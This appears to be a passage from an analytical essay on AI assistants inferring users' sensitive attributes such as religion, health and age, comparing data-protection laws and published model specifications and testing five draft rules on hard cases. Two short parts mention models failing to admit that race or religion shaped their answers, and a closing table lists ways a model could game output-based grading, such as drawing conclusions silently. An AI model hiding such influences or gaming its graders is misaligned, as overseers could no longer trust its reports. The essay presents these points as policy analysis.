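None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they want to streamline AI training and keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which is separate from its definition of sensitive data. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), criticizes the governments' position because it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. The governments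 still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the exception may change, and for now the three judgments apply without it.

### California: the purpose of inferring

California's privacy law relies on purpose more explicitly. Section 1798.121 of the state's Civil Code lets consumers tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information, including information that reveals their religious beliefs. The business may then use it mainly for what an average consumer would expect from the service. Subdivision (d) exempts information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". Some AI companies' privacy policies use similar wording.

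The state's regulations illustrate the exemption with a website where people search for articles about their own health conditions. The site can use a search term to find articles without offering a right to limit, as long as it doesn't use the term to infer characteristics about the person. Similarly, with the plain plan, the developer can foresee that the request will suggest the user's religion, but processes it to suggest dinners. A foreseen inference therefore falls outside the right to limit, although the rest of the privacy law still protects the request as ordinary personal information.

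Section 1798.121 protects intended inferences less than one might expect. People can object, but a business doesn't have to ask them first, so it may keep a religion log until a user tells it to stop. Users who don't know about the log are unlikely to object. Even an objection might not change the pork-free menu, because an average consumer could reasonably expect a meal planner to take account of Ramadan. That result seems more sensible than the UK's requirement of explicit consent.

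Two developers hold identical records containing a note about late dinners, but only one wants to use the note to identify Muslims. If the note counts as sensitive information at all, the exemption means that only that developer has to honour a request to limit its use. Because the records are identical, an investigator would need evidence from emails, sales material or a later use of the list to tell which developer has that aim.

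### Colorado: the use of the inference

Under the Colorado Privacy Act, a business needs a person's consent before it processes sensitive data. The state attorney general's rules under the Act, in force since July 2023, extend this requirement to "sensitive data inferences", which are inferences that a business makes from personal data and that "are used to indicate" attributes such as religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. In one of the rules' examples, a business uses location data to infer that someone visited a mosque, and uses that to infer their religion. In another, browsing data become sensitive when they produce a profile that indicates a person's sexual orientation.

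This definition doesn't cover a foreseen inference that nobody draws. It is less clear whether it covers one that a model draws but doesn't use. On a narrow reading, the business has to use the inference as a sign of religion, so a passing conclusion inside a model isn't enough. A broader reading treats any conclusion that the user is Muslim as indicating their religion as soon as the model reaches it. The narrow reading fits the wording and the mosque example better. It also wouldn't require investigators to establish what a model inferred but didn't state, which the research on probes suggests they often couldn't do. The caterer's note is probably outside the definition on either reading, because the assistant's developer doesn't make the inference.

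The pork-free menu does use an inference, but Colorado has an exception that might cover it. For people over 13, a business can process a sensitive inference without consent if it meets four conditions:

- the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context;
- the business permanently deletes the data and the inference within 24 hours;
- it doesn't share them with processors, affiliates or third parties;
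- it uses them only for the purpose it disclosed.

An assistant that leaves out pork and then forgets the conversation could qualify. The religion log couldn't, because its purpose is to keep the inference. The exception is hard to use in real products. Many assistants keep chat histories for longer than a day. And if the meal planner runs on another company's model, the app business sends that company every request, which probably counts as sharing data with a processor. In Colorado, the menu therefore differs from the log in whether users would expect the use and whether the inference is kept afterward, not in intention, since the developer may intend the inference in both.

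### The AI Act: biometric categories

The EU's AI Act bans one kind of intended inference. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that categorise individuals based on their biometric data to "deduce or infer" their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as those software takes from a face or voice. The ban doesn't cover inferences about health, labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some law enforcement uses.

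It doesn't apply to a typed request for dinners, whatever the developer wants to learn from it. It could apply if the meal planner took spoken requests and sorted users by race based on their voices.

Inferences that are foreseen but not intended are mostly allowed. Under the Act, a biometric categorisation system is one whose purpose is to assign people to categories, so speech recognition that handles many accents isn't covered merely because an accent can suggest where someone's family comes from. The definition also excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service and "strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give the example of an online shop's filter that categorises customers' faces or bodies so that they can preview a product. A lipstick filter has to detect skin tone, which predictably hints at ethnicity,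 but the shop needs only the colour.

The exception depends on more than the developer's intent. The feature must be technically necessary to the main service, and the recitals add that a business must not include it to get around the rules. A shop that added a religion classifier to its lipstick filter couldn't qualify by calling the classifier ancillary. Getting users' consent wouldn't make the classifier lawful either, because Article 5, unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, has no exception for consent.

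## What published specifications and product rules say now

Companies that build AI assistants also write their own rules. Some cover matters that data protection law leaves to the company, such as what an assistant should do when a user appears to be manic. OpenAI's Model Spec is the most useful place to start because the company rewrote it on October 29, 2026, and added a section on how the model should use the information it has about people.

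OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec partly encourages inference. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says its models "need to understand human intentions and values" so that they can use good judgment where their instructions run out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the other four values: minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. To grasp what people want, and not just follow their words, a model has to infer things they haven't stated. For example, it might infer that someone planning Ramadan dinners would rather not have pork.

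*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new document warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. GPT, as the document now calls the assistant, may predict what a user would choose on reflection, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as a choice the user has already made. The passage is about things like angry emails that the sender might regret. If it also applies to menus, GPT can guess that the user avoids pork but should leave the decision to them.

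### From other people's secrets to the user's own context

The previous approach to privacy was mostly about third parties. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made a general commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". The detailed rule required the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was somewhere online. That rule fits a request for an official's home phone number. It might also block an office manager who pastes in a colleague's dinner request and asks what religion the colleague is, though the assistant would be guessing the answer rather than looking it up. It doesn't fit the original dinner request, which concerns only the user and doesn't ask for private information.

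The 2025 version did cover inferences from a user's history in its rules on authority. Its lowest-ranking rules, called guidelines, can give way to "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". In March 2026 OpenAI explained that more important defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, give way only to explicit instructions. So an assistant that has inferred a user's religion could adjust its tone, but it shouldn't quietly change its account of evolution to fit that religion. This rule limits how the assistant uses an inference, whether or not it was trying to make one.

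The October 2026 section is called "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide for IT teams, describes its main principles:

- GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the context is out of date, misread or wrong for the audience.
- It should not save a request made for one occasion as a lasting preference, unless the user says it is one.
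- It should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded.
- If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask.
- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and correctly.
- A preference it has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

These principles apply when GPT uses, saves or mentions a conclusion about its user, whether or not anybody wanted it to reach that conclusion. None of them forbids GPT from reaching one.

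The plain plan complies easily. The rule about one-off requests also addresses the complaint of the study participant whose passing remark had become a "core memory", because the assistant would not treat a week of late dinners as a lasting habit.

In the case of the pork-free menu, the user's religion is unclear and sensitive, so GPT should either state its assumption or ask. That seems a sensible response to a harmless inference, and much milder than a ban. However, Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as telling GPT to integrate context "silently or naturally" when possible, and an assistant that silently chose chicken might satisfy that passage while breaching the one about sensitive assumptions. Stating the assumption also has a drawback, because "I've assumed you're Muslim" prompts the user to confirm or deny it. GPT can avoid this problem by asking which foods to leave out.

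KIberblick suggests that teams test the new principles by asking the model why it personalised an answer. This is a weak test, because models in the experiments described earlier often failed to acknowledge the influence of race or religion. A model's private reasoning would be somewhat better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't show it to users or developers, except perhaps in summary.

### The religion log and the caterer

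The principles on context help less with the religion log. If a user seems to want to keep their faith private but never says so, the developer's explicit instruction to record it takes priority over that inferred preference. Even an outright objection might not prevent the logging, because developers outrank users.

The rules most likely to forbid the log are the root rules, which no developer can override. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the new one puts more emphasis on using root rules to stop models from "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". It is debatable whether filling in a field that only the developer can read counts as exposing anything. The log might well break UK law, but the model usually can't determine whether users have consented. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely has information about what safeguards exist outside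 the conversation.

The new version also leaves unchanged a red line against using OpenAI's models for "persecution or mass surveillance". This would presumably cover a government that wanted a register of Muslims, but probably not an advertiser's mailing list, even though the two databases could look much the same.

The relevant principle for the caterer's note is contextual integrity, which the document shares with Nissenbaum's theory. KIberblick reports an example in which a woman has previously told GPT that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The example is easy because GPT didn't have to infer the pregnancy and because her colleagues don't need any part of that information for the task, whereas a caterer does need to know when to deliver.

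This supports Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version, that many of its examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Almost everyone agrees that a status report shouldn't announce a pregnancy. It would be more useful to know whether GPT may ask the organiser of a team dinner for alcohol-free drinks and no soft cheese. *InferPriv* measured cues of this kind.

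The document's guidance on side effects might help the caterer's customer, because an unwanted disclosure is a side effect of sending the note. That guidance, which OpenAI described in March, favours reversible steps and is meant to reduce bad surprises. The 2025 version gives sending an email as an example of an action that can be hard or impossible to undo. But the October revision moved the guidance from root level to user level, so users and developers can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports a Claude model's assessment that it made no functional difference.

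OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules, as Constantin also notes.

### Rules that require an inference about health

OpenAI restrains inferences about people in some of its rules but relies on them in others. On October 27, 2025, it extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover "signs of delusions and mania". The section's examples show the model acknowledging a user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or could be harmful.

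People who are manic rarely say so. A user is more likely to write that they have slept two hours a night all week, feel wonderful, and are about to put their savings into a friend's company. To respond as the section requires, the model has to infer something about the user's mental state that the user hasn't said and may not know.

That inference is intended, as a means of protecting the user. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to "more accurately detect and respond to potential signs of mental and emotional distress", with guidance from mental health experts. By Bratman's marks, this inference is clearly intended. The company worked out how to get it and tried again when its models missed the signs. It also acted on the results. A program called a router was already sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models that handled them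 better. A specification that banned every intended inference about a sensitive attribute would ban this one too.

A defender of such a ban could rightly say that, for some messages, the model responds to what the user wrote and diagnoses nobody. For example, anyone can advise a person who hasn't slept to wait a week before investing, without forming a view of their health. But a model that has to avoid reinforcing a delusion needs to decide whether it is dealing with one. The same difficulty arises with the Ramadan fast and the religion of the person keeping it.

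In system prompts published in 2025, Anthropic told its Claude models to watch for signs that someone was unknowingly experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to share any concerns openly. If a model does this instead of silently changing course, the user can correct a mistaken inference, for example by explaining that they are writing a novel.

A company can also share its inferences with other people. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that a small team would review cases in which its systems detected potential self-harm by a teenager with a linked account, and would alert the parents if there were signs of acute distress. The parents would then learn what the company had inferred about their child's health, though they may be the people the child least wants to know. Many parents would still want to be told. The size of the danger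 could justify the alert, and this argument would be no stronger if the company had come across the signs by accident.

### Inferring age to protect teenagers

Age prediction is the largest deliberate inference that OpenAI makes about its users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. For example, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them, and should point them towards trusted adults when serious risks arise. These principles are of little use unless OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. According to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, OpenAI paired the update with an age-prediction classifier on consumer ChatGPT plans.

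OpenAI said in January 2026 that the classifier uses the age a user states, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. Adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can restore full access by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie.

OpenAI said that when it isn't confident about someone's age, it will default to the teenage experience, so it acts on a weak inference as though it were a strong one. This differs from the UK's old certainty test, under which stricter rules applied to more certain inferences.

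Some invented numbers show what this involves. Suppose that 10,000 of a service's 100,000 users are under 18.

| | Cautious about labelling adults | Cautious about missing teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers identified | 9,000 (90%) | 9,700 (97%) |
| Adults wrongly labelled | 4,500 (5%) | 13,500 (15%) |
| Share of labelled users who are adults | 33% | 58% |

With the second setting, most of the people labelled as teenagers are adults. A company can defend that if missing a teenager is much worse than inconveniencing an adult, and if the adult can easily correct the mistake. Neither condition holds for a list of users by religion. Even with age, an adult who never asked for the guess has to give the company or its contractor a photograph or an identity document to correct it.

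Age isn't special category data, and most people don't hide it, so inferring it is less sensitive than inferring health or faith. But it shows that a company can have a good reason to deliberately infer something about every user, even though the great majority gain nothing from it.

By contrast, the version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026 tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are explicit or implicit signs that it is talking to a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. As in an ordinary certainty test, weak evidence is a reason not to act. The difference partly reflects the products, since Anthropic required users of its own chat app to be adults while OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT from age 13.

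### What Anthropic and Google say about sensitive matters

The constitution relies more on Claude's judgment than on specific privacy rules. It lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the many values Claude should weigh. It also sets some protections that businesses using Claude can't remove. One is that Claude should refuse to help with illegal acts against users, such as unauthorised data collection and illegal discrimination.

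For the religion log, this makes the firm rule depend on where the user lives. In the UK, Claude should refuse if it can tell that the business has no valid legal condition for the log. In California, the same instruction could be lawful, so Claude would have to weigh privacy against the business's reasons. It might still refuse, but the constitution gives less guidance on that decision than a rule on profiling would.

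In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google services. Google said at the launch that it aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but that Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks.

"Proactive" makes the rule depend on who raises the subject. If a user asks Gemini to suggest a restaurant, it shouldn't open with a remark about the clinic appointments in their inbox. The dinner request is harder to classify. An assistant that leaves out pork is arguably responding to the user's mention of Ramadan, but it is also arguably assuming their religion, which they didn't mention. It is also unclear whether "making" an assumption means reaching a conclusion or only voicing it. A user would notice a voiced conclusion, but reaching one would matter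 more in a system that can read years of email.

### A certainty test for voices

Speech gives a model further clues, and a voice assistant asked to describe a user may answer from the sound of their voice alone. In August 2024, OpenAI addressed this in its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company distinguished between two kinds of request.

OpenAI trained the model to handle two kinds of request about a speaker differently. The first asks for something that nobody could determine from audio alone, such as the speaker's race, religious beliefs, political views, intelligence, sexual preference or criminal history. OpenAI called answers to these requests "ungrounded inference" and trained the model to refuse. The second asks for something that audio could plausibly support, such as an accent or nationality. OpenAI trained the model to hedge its answers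 to these, for example by saying that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

This test of certainty works in the opposite way to the ICO's 2019 test. OpenAI had its model refuse when the evidence was too poor and answer when it was good enough. Each test suits its purpose, because the ICO wanted to protect facts that people could discover, while a model that guesses a stranger's intelligence or criminal record from their voice is mainly producing prejudice.

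The voice test is weak as a privacy rule because it protects religion only on the ground that voices are bad evidence of it. In the dinner request the evidence is good, so a rule that permits well-supported inferences would let the assistant tell the user, or anyone else who asked, that the user is probably Muslim. Such a rule would also protect people less as models improved. If researchers found that a model could reliably detect early Parkinson's disease from speech, the assistant would switch from refusing to infer the condition to giving a hedged answer, just when the inference became dangerous to the speaker.

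The test also doesn't depend on intention, so it gives the same result for a language teacher who wants to identify a student's accent as for an employer who wants to screen out foreigners.

### Memory, advertising and the privacy policy

Product rules can cover things that a rule for the model can't, such as a separate program that reads transcripts. When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it was steering the product away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. This rule depends on the topic of the information, so it should keep "has diabetes" out of the assistant's memory, but "wants dinner after sunset this month" is on its face a note about food. The October 2026 principle about one-off requests may be more useful for such a note, because it applies to any subject.

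OpenAI's first advertising rules also restricted ads by topic. In January 2026 the company announced that ads in ChatGPT would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also said it would not show ads to users who had said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18. The second rule uses an inference about age to protect users from the commercial use of other inferences about them.

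A topic rule is easy to explain and to check, since an outsider can open a conversation about depression and see whether an ad appears. It works less well when a conversation on an ordinary topic contains a sensitive clue. For example, a grocery ad beside a week of Ramadan dinners would count as near the topic of cooking, even though the dinners suggest the user's religion. The rule also requires some sorting of messages by sensitive subject, because a company's software has to recognise conversations about mental health to keep ads away from them. That is tolerable if the software deletes the result once it has placed the ad elsewhere.

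In a section called "No other objectives", the Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising the model's responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue. OpenAI would break this commitment if GPT asked leading questions about religion so that OpenAI could sell more valuable ads. Asking a question to improve the menu would be consistent with it, even if the answer later turned out to be worth money. The commitment covers only OpenAI's own aims, so it doesn't restrict a separate business that builds a meal planner on OpenAI's model and wants the list for itself.

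OpenAI's privacy policy has the clearest statement about purpose. In the version ConductAtlas captured on March 10, 2026, OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer" (*No Sensitive Data Inference Processing*, 2026). The wording closely follows the exemption in California's privacy law.

Read literally, the sentence covers inferences from sensitive data but not inferences of sensitive attributes from ordinary data. If a request for late dinners is ordinary data, inferring the user's religion from it might not break the promise. A regulator might well object that the conclusion is itself sensitive.

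The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the rules on distress. If a user writes about their bipolar disorder and the model concludes that they are becoming manic, it has used health information to infer something further about the user's health. Even if OpenAI's purpose was to keep the user safe, the inference was the means of doing so, which makes it intended on the definition used here. The company may have a good legal answer, perhaps that making a passing judgment within one reply isn't inferring a "characteristic". Most users would be glad of the exception, but they wouldn't guess from the sentence that it exists.

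ConductAtlas classes this provision as common, with similar ones on 273 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but that count is a poor guide to how many companies have made the same promise. In one of the clauses ConductAtlas counts as similar, the company behind the video generator Kling AI says only that it processes data for "necessary purposes" and "secondary purposes", by human and automated means.

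### What triggers each rule

The rules fall into four groups according to what triggers them: somebody's intention, the strength of the evidence, how the assistant uses the information, or the information's subject matter. Several rules have more than one trigger. The two that depend on intention are promises by OpenAI about its own purposes, so they are the hardest for an outsider to check. "Use" in the table includes storing information and passing it on.

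| Rule | Main trigger | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's privacy policy, March 2026 | Intent | Rules out processing sensitive data in order to infer characteristics |
| "No other objectives" in the Model Spec | Intent | Rules out optimising responses for revenue |
| GPT-4o voice rule, 2024 | Certainty | Refuses if audio can't support the answer, hedges if it can |
| Age in Anthropic's constitution | Certainty | Acts on signs of a minor, but not on inconclusive ones |
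| ChatGPT age prediction | Certainty, reversed | Applies teenage protections when in doubt |
| Context rules in the Model Spec, October 2026 | Use, with certainty and topic | Limits using, saving and mentioning; asks if a matter is unclear or sensitive |
| User protections in Anthropic's constitution | Use | Refuses help with illegal acts against users |
| Privacy rule in the Model Spec, October 2025 | Topic | Refuses requests for private information about people |
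| Self-harm, delusions and mania | Topic | Requires the model to respond to signs of danger |
| Gemini's personalisation | Topic, and who raises it | Avoids proactive assumptions about matters such as health |
| ChatGPT memory, 2024 | Topic, and who raises it | Avoids saving health details unless asked |
| ChatGPT advertising, January 2026 | Topic | Keeps ads away from subjects such as health and politics |

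## Five possible rules compared on hard cases

Many of these company rules combine several triggers, so it is hard to tell how well any one trigger would work alone. The five draft rules below keep the triggers mostly separate. Each is one sentence that could appear in a model specification.

- A, the no-inference rule: Do not draw conclusions about a person's sensitive attributes that go beyond what the person has stated.
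- B, the no-seeking rule: Do not try to find out a person's sensitive attributes or help anyone else to, but carry on as normal if you learn one in the course of other work.
- C, the certainty rule: Do not store, mention, act on or pass on a conclusion about a sensitive attribute if you are reasonably certain of it.
- D, the need rule: You may draw conclusions about sensitive attributes, but do not store them, mention them, act on them or pass them on unless the user's request needs it.
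- E, the double-effect rule: Do work that leads you or anyone else to a conclusion about a sensitive attribute only if the work does not rely on that conclusion, its benefits justify the exposure, and you have kept the exposure to a minimum.

Only the no-seeking rule and the double-effect rule depend on the difference between intended and foreseen inferences. The certainty rule resembles the certainty test in the ICO's 2019 guidance. None of the five rules covers facts that users state outright.

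### Six cases

1. Distress. A user wants help with a note to go with the record collection they are giving away, and adds that everyone will be better off soon. They don't mention suicide.
2. Child. A user asks for a strict diet to follow before school picture day. The rules treat age as a sensitive attribute here.
3. Hotel. An assistant's memory includes a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitors but doesn't name diabetes. A travel coordinator asks what the user needs in a room. The case is adapted from Huang and colleagues.
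4. Accent. Someone phones a voice assistant about a late parcel. Their accent suggests where they grew up, and perhaps their ethnicity.
5. Question. A user with a year of chat history asks what the assistant can tell about them.
6. Order. A developer tells the assistant to record each user's religion, and the users haven't agreed to it.

The table shows what the assistant would do under each rule if it followed the wording literally. An asterisk marks a verdict that looks wrong.

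| Case | A: no inference | B: no seeking | C: certainty | D: need | E: double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Ignore the signs* | Respond to the signs, but don't ask about them* | Respond to faint signs, ignore clear ones* | Ignore the signs* | Ignore the signs* |
| Child | Treat the user as an adult* | Take care, but don't ask the user's age* | Take care until certain, then stop* | Treat the user as an adult* | Treat the user as an adult* |
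| Hotel | May mention the insulin* | May mention the insulin* | May mention the insulin* | May mention the insulin* | Ask for a refrigerator and give no reason |
| Accent | Help, and conclude nothing about origins | Help, and may remark on origins* | Help, and may remark on origins if unsure* | Help, and don't mention origins | Help, and don't mention origins |
| Question | Repeat only what the user has stated* | Don't look for anything new* | Share guesses, withhold firm conclusions* | Answer | Refuse* |
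| Order | Refuse | Refuse | Record guesses only* | Refuse | Refuse |

The need rule and the double-effect rule each get three cases right, though not the same three. The reasons for the failures are more useful than the tally, which doesn't mean much because other cases would change it.

### The distressed user and the child

All five rules work badly in the case of the distressed user. The no-inference rule forbids the assistant to notice anything. The double-effect rule lets it notice the distress but not rely on what it noticed, as a kind response would. The no-seeking rule works better, because the assistant may respond to signs it happens to see, but it can't ask the direct question that might settle the matter. The certainty rule is the strangest, since the assistant has to stop responding once the signs become clear.

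The need rule fails because the user asked only for help with a note. The user does need more than that, but if the rule covered needs beyond the request, a developer who wants a religion log could claim that users "need" better recipes. It is safer to add a narrow exception that lets the assistant seek or use a conclusion when someone's safety depends on it. The same exception would fix the other four rules, and it also covers the child, because a strict diet can harm someone who is still growing.

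The exception leaves open how hard the assistant should look for warning signs. It could respond only to those in the current conversation, or it could also search a year of old conversations.

Doctors have dealt with a similar question for longer, because a scan ordered for one reason often shows something else. In 2013, *Anticipate and Communicate*, a report by the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (PCSBI), sorted medical results into five types, based on what the practitioner was looking for and what anyone could have expected. The table lists each type beside its nearest equivalent for an assistant.

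| Type of finding | Medical example | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | A blood sugar test for diabetes | The order to record religion |
| Incidental, anticipatable | A colon scan that shows a mass on a kidney | The coordinator works out that the user is diabetic |
| Incidental, unanticipatable | A gene variant that nobody had linked to disease when the customer sent the sample | A turn of phrase that researchers later link to an illness |
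| Secondary | A laboratory sequences a patient's genes for one purpose and also checks for conditions on an expert list | Signs of suicidal distress, if the company has its models look for them |
| Discovery | A whole-body "wellness scan" | The user who asks what the assistant can tell about them |

An anticipatable finding is close to what this comparison calls a foreseen inference. A rare finding is still anticipatable if people know it is possible. For example, tests on a kidney donor and recipient sometimes reveal that they aren't biologically related as they believed. PCSBI says researchers should plan for findings like this, get a review board to approve the plan, and tell participants beforehand what might turn up. The plan doesn't have to include disclosure, and many people argue that practitioners often shouldn't reveal mistaken paternity. Researchers also need a process to handle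 findings that nobody could have predicted.

Medicine doesn't treat a finding that was deliberately sought as worse than a by-product. Practitioners seek secondary findings on purpose, usually because an expert body recommends it. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised laboratories doing large-scale sequencing for patients to look for variants behind 24 traits. PCSBI expected such lists to grow as experts worked out which by-products were worth seeking. It concluded that researchers have no general duty to look for secondary findings, but that those who look should tell participants.

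An AI company could work the same way. It would publish a short list of things its models look for, with a reason for each and a plan for what happens when a model finds it. The list would include suicidal distress but not religion. The company would also need to plan for other inferences it can predict, but its models would not need to look for them. This would fix the no-seeking rule while keeping its presumption against seeking.

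The comparison has limits. A doctor has duties to the patient, and the main difficulty is often whether to tell the patient what the test found, whereas with an assistant the greater worry is usually that somebody else will find out. Looking can also do harm when the finding turns out not to matter. PCSBI describes a woman whose doctors found a small brain tumour after she collapsed during a marathon. She has watched it anxiously for almost ten years, though it may never affect her health. A mistaken question about suicide probably does a user much less harm than that, but a mistaken alert to their family could be serious.

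Colorado regulators considered a similar distinction for children, between not looking for a user's age and ignoring an estimate the business already uses for advertising. The Colorado Department of Law's *Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) listed factors that could show a business was wilfully disregarding that a user is a minor. One was that the business had estimated the user's age from their data and used the estimate to target ads to them. But the draft didn't require businesses to collect ages that they wouldn't otherwise collect.

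The assistant in the child's case can also choose a response that does little harm if its guess about the user's age is wrong. It can decline to write a strict diet and suggest talking to a doctor, which is reasonable advice for many adults too. It doesn't need to tell the user that they sound about twelve.

### Repairs for the other four cases

In the hotel case, the first four rules fail because they cover only conclusions that the assistant draws. The record states that the user buys insulin, so the assistant can repeat this without drawing any conclusion, and the coordinator then draws one. Only the double-effect rule covers conclusions that other people draw. The need rule could cover them too if it forbade the assistant to pass on clues as well as conclusions.

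Sometimes the assistant can't do the task without including a revealing clue, such as when the hotel has to guarantee cold storage for medicine. In such cases, Huang and colleagues recommend that the assistant explain the risk to the user and get approval before sending the message. This seems right for a hotel booking, but it would be tiresome for every email. Monteiro and colleagues warn that asking permission for each action may put "an untenable burden" on people.

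The accent case shows why a ban on seeking isn't enough. A voice assistant has to process a caller's accent to understand the words. Because it never set out to learn the caller's origins, the no-seeking rule allows it to remark on them or quietly treat the caller differently. The quiet difference in treatment is the greater danger. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) cites earlier research which found that dialect alone could lead models to suggest less prestigious jobs and harsher sentences for hypothetical criminals. The obvious fix is to restrict what the assistant does with conclusions it didn't seek, which makes the no-seeking rule close to the need rule.

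Only the need rule lets the assistant answer a user who asks what it can tell about them. The double-effect rule forbids this because the conclusions are the purpose of the request. An exception for consent would fix the problem, since the user is asking about themselves. The assistant should still be careful, because the chat history may not all be about the person asking. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some inferences came from another person who shared the account, or from documents the participant had pasted in.

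The assistant may also recall things from outside the conversation. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name and professional background and asked what it knew about the user. The model recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people they tried. A good answer would therefore separate what the user said, what the model already knew and what it worked out. The assistant also shouldn't save the answer to memory unless the user wants that.

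Under four of the five rules, the assistant refuses the order to record religion. Under the certainty rule, it logs its weakest guesses and leaves out the people it is sure about. If the rule were reversed, the developer would get an accurate list, which is no better, so certainty can't be the only test. The need rule forbids the recording because the order comes from the developer and no user's request depends on it. An app that matches people for marriage within their faith can ask them their religion, and none of the five rules restricts what it does with the answer.

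After these repairs, the need rule might read: "You may draw conclusions about sensitive attributes, but do not store, mention, act on, or pass on those conclusions, or pass on clues to them, unless the user's request or someone's safety requires it. Even then, do no more than is necessary."

### How users reacted to inferences about themselves

The asterisks in the first table depend on assumptions about what people want. In a study published in May 2026, Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 people, each of whom uploaded an export of their ChatGPT history. A program extracted facts from up to 100 of each person's recent conversations, drew inferences from those facts, and scored each inference for sensitivity. It produced an average of about 411 inferences per person.

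Each participant chose one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The program then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. One participant had only 11 inferences to rate, so the total was 215.

Participants were more interested than upset, averaging 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset" on five-point scales. Their average comfort with the system having made an inference was about 4, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 of that kind had an average comfort of 1.74, while 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she saw the system had inferred that she might be socially isolated.

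Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they rated accurate and 22 that they rated inaccurate. This suggests that a rule covering only firm conclusions, or only weak ones, would miss much of what bothers people, although an inference's accuracy isn't the same as the model's confidence in it.

The need rule fits the results better. Participants were more comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve their conversations if they thought the inference was useful for the system to know. Usefulness made almost no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it. Participants were also less comfortable with advertisers and outside tools than with the AI company, which fits the rule too. Even the nine participants with high privacy concern were fairly comfortable with the AI company, at 3.56.

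The study can't show whether people mind intended inferences more than foreseen ones, because all the inferences its program made were intended. The closest evidence is about what the participants themselves were trying to do. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a class on acting for business, and objected when the program recorded an interest in acting.

A study this small is good evidence that certain reactions exist and of the reasons people give for them, but poor evidence of how common they are. Even if the 18 people had been a random sample of users, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true figure from about 55% to 91%. They weren't a random sample, and anyone who hated the idea of uploading their chats presumably didn't volunteer.

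Small samples also miss small groups, which matters for rules meant to protect minorities. If a rule would badly hurt one user in 20, the chance that a random sample of 18 includes no such user is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. One participant was uneasy about an inference from legal records that touched on gender identity, and mentioned the political climate. A slightly different sample might not have included anyone with that concern.

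The gap between the AI company and everyone else is more reliable, because each participant rated all three uses of the same inferences. But participants saw these inferences in a research tool that showed the evidence for each one, and they might react differently if they first learned of an inference from an advertisement. There is little other evidence. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalised models affect people over time, but it instructed its models not to speculate about participants, and it identifies the effects of inferred attributes as an important research gap.

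### Training, grading and gaming the rules

Someone also has to be able to tell whether a model is following the rule. Graders often see only what the model writes, and training often rewards the model based only on that text.

| Rule | What outputs can show | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| A: no inference | Conclusions the model voices | Draw the conclusion silently, or let another program draw it |
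| B: no seeking | Needless questions and searches | Offer a quiz about weekend habits and treat the religion it reveals as a by-product |
| C: certainty | Confidence the model expresses | Write "possibly Muslim" every time |
| D: need | Mentions, clues and differences between answers | Define the user's request very broadly |
| E: double effect | Exposure that other wording would avoid | Describe the purpose narrowly and exaggerate the benefit |

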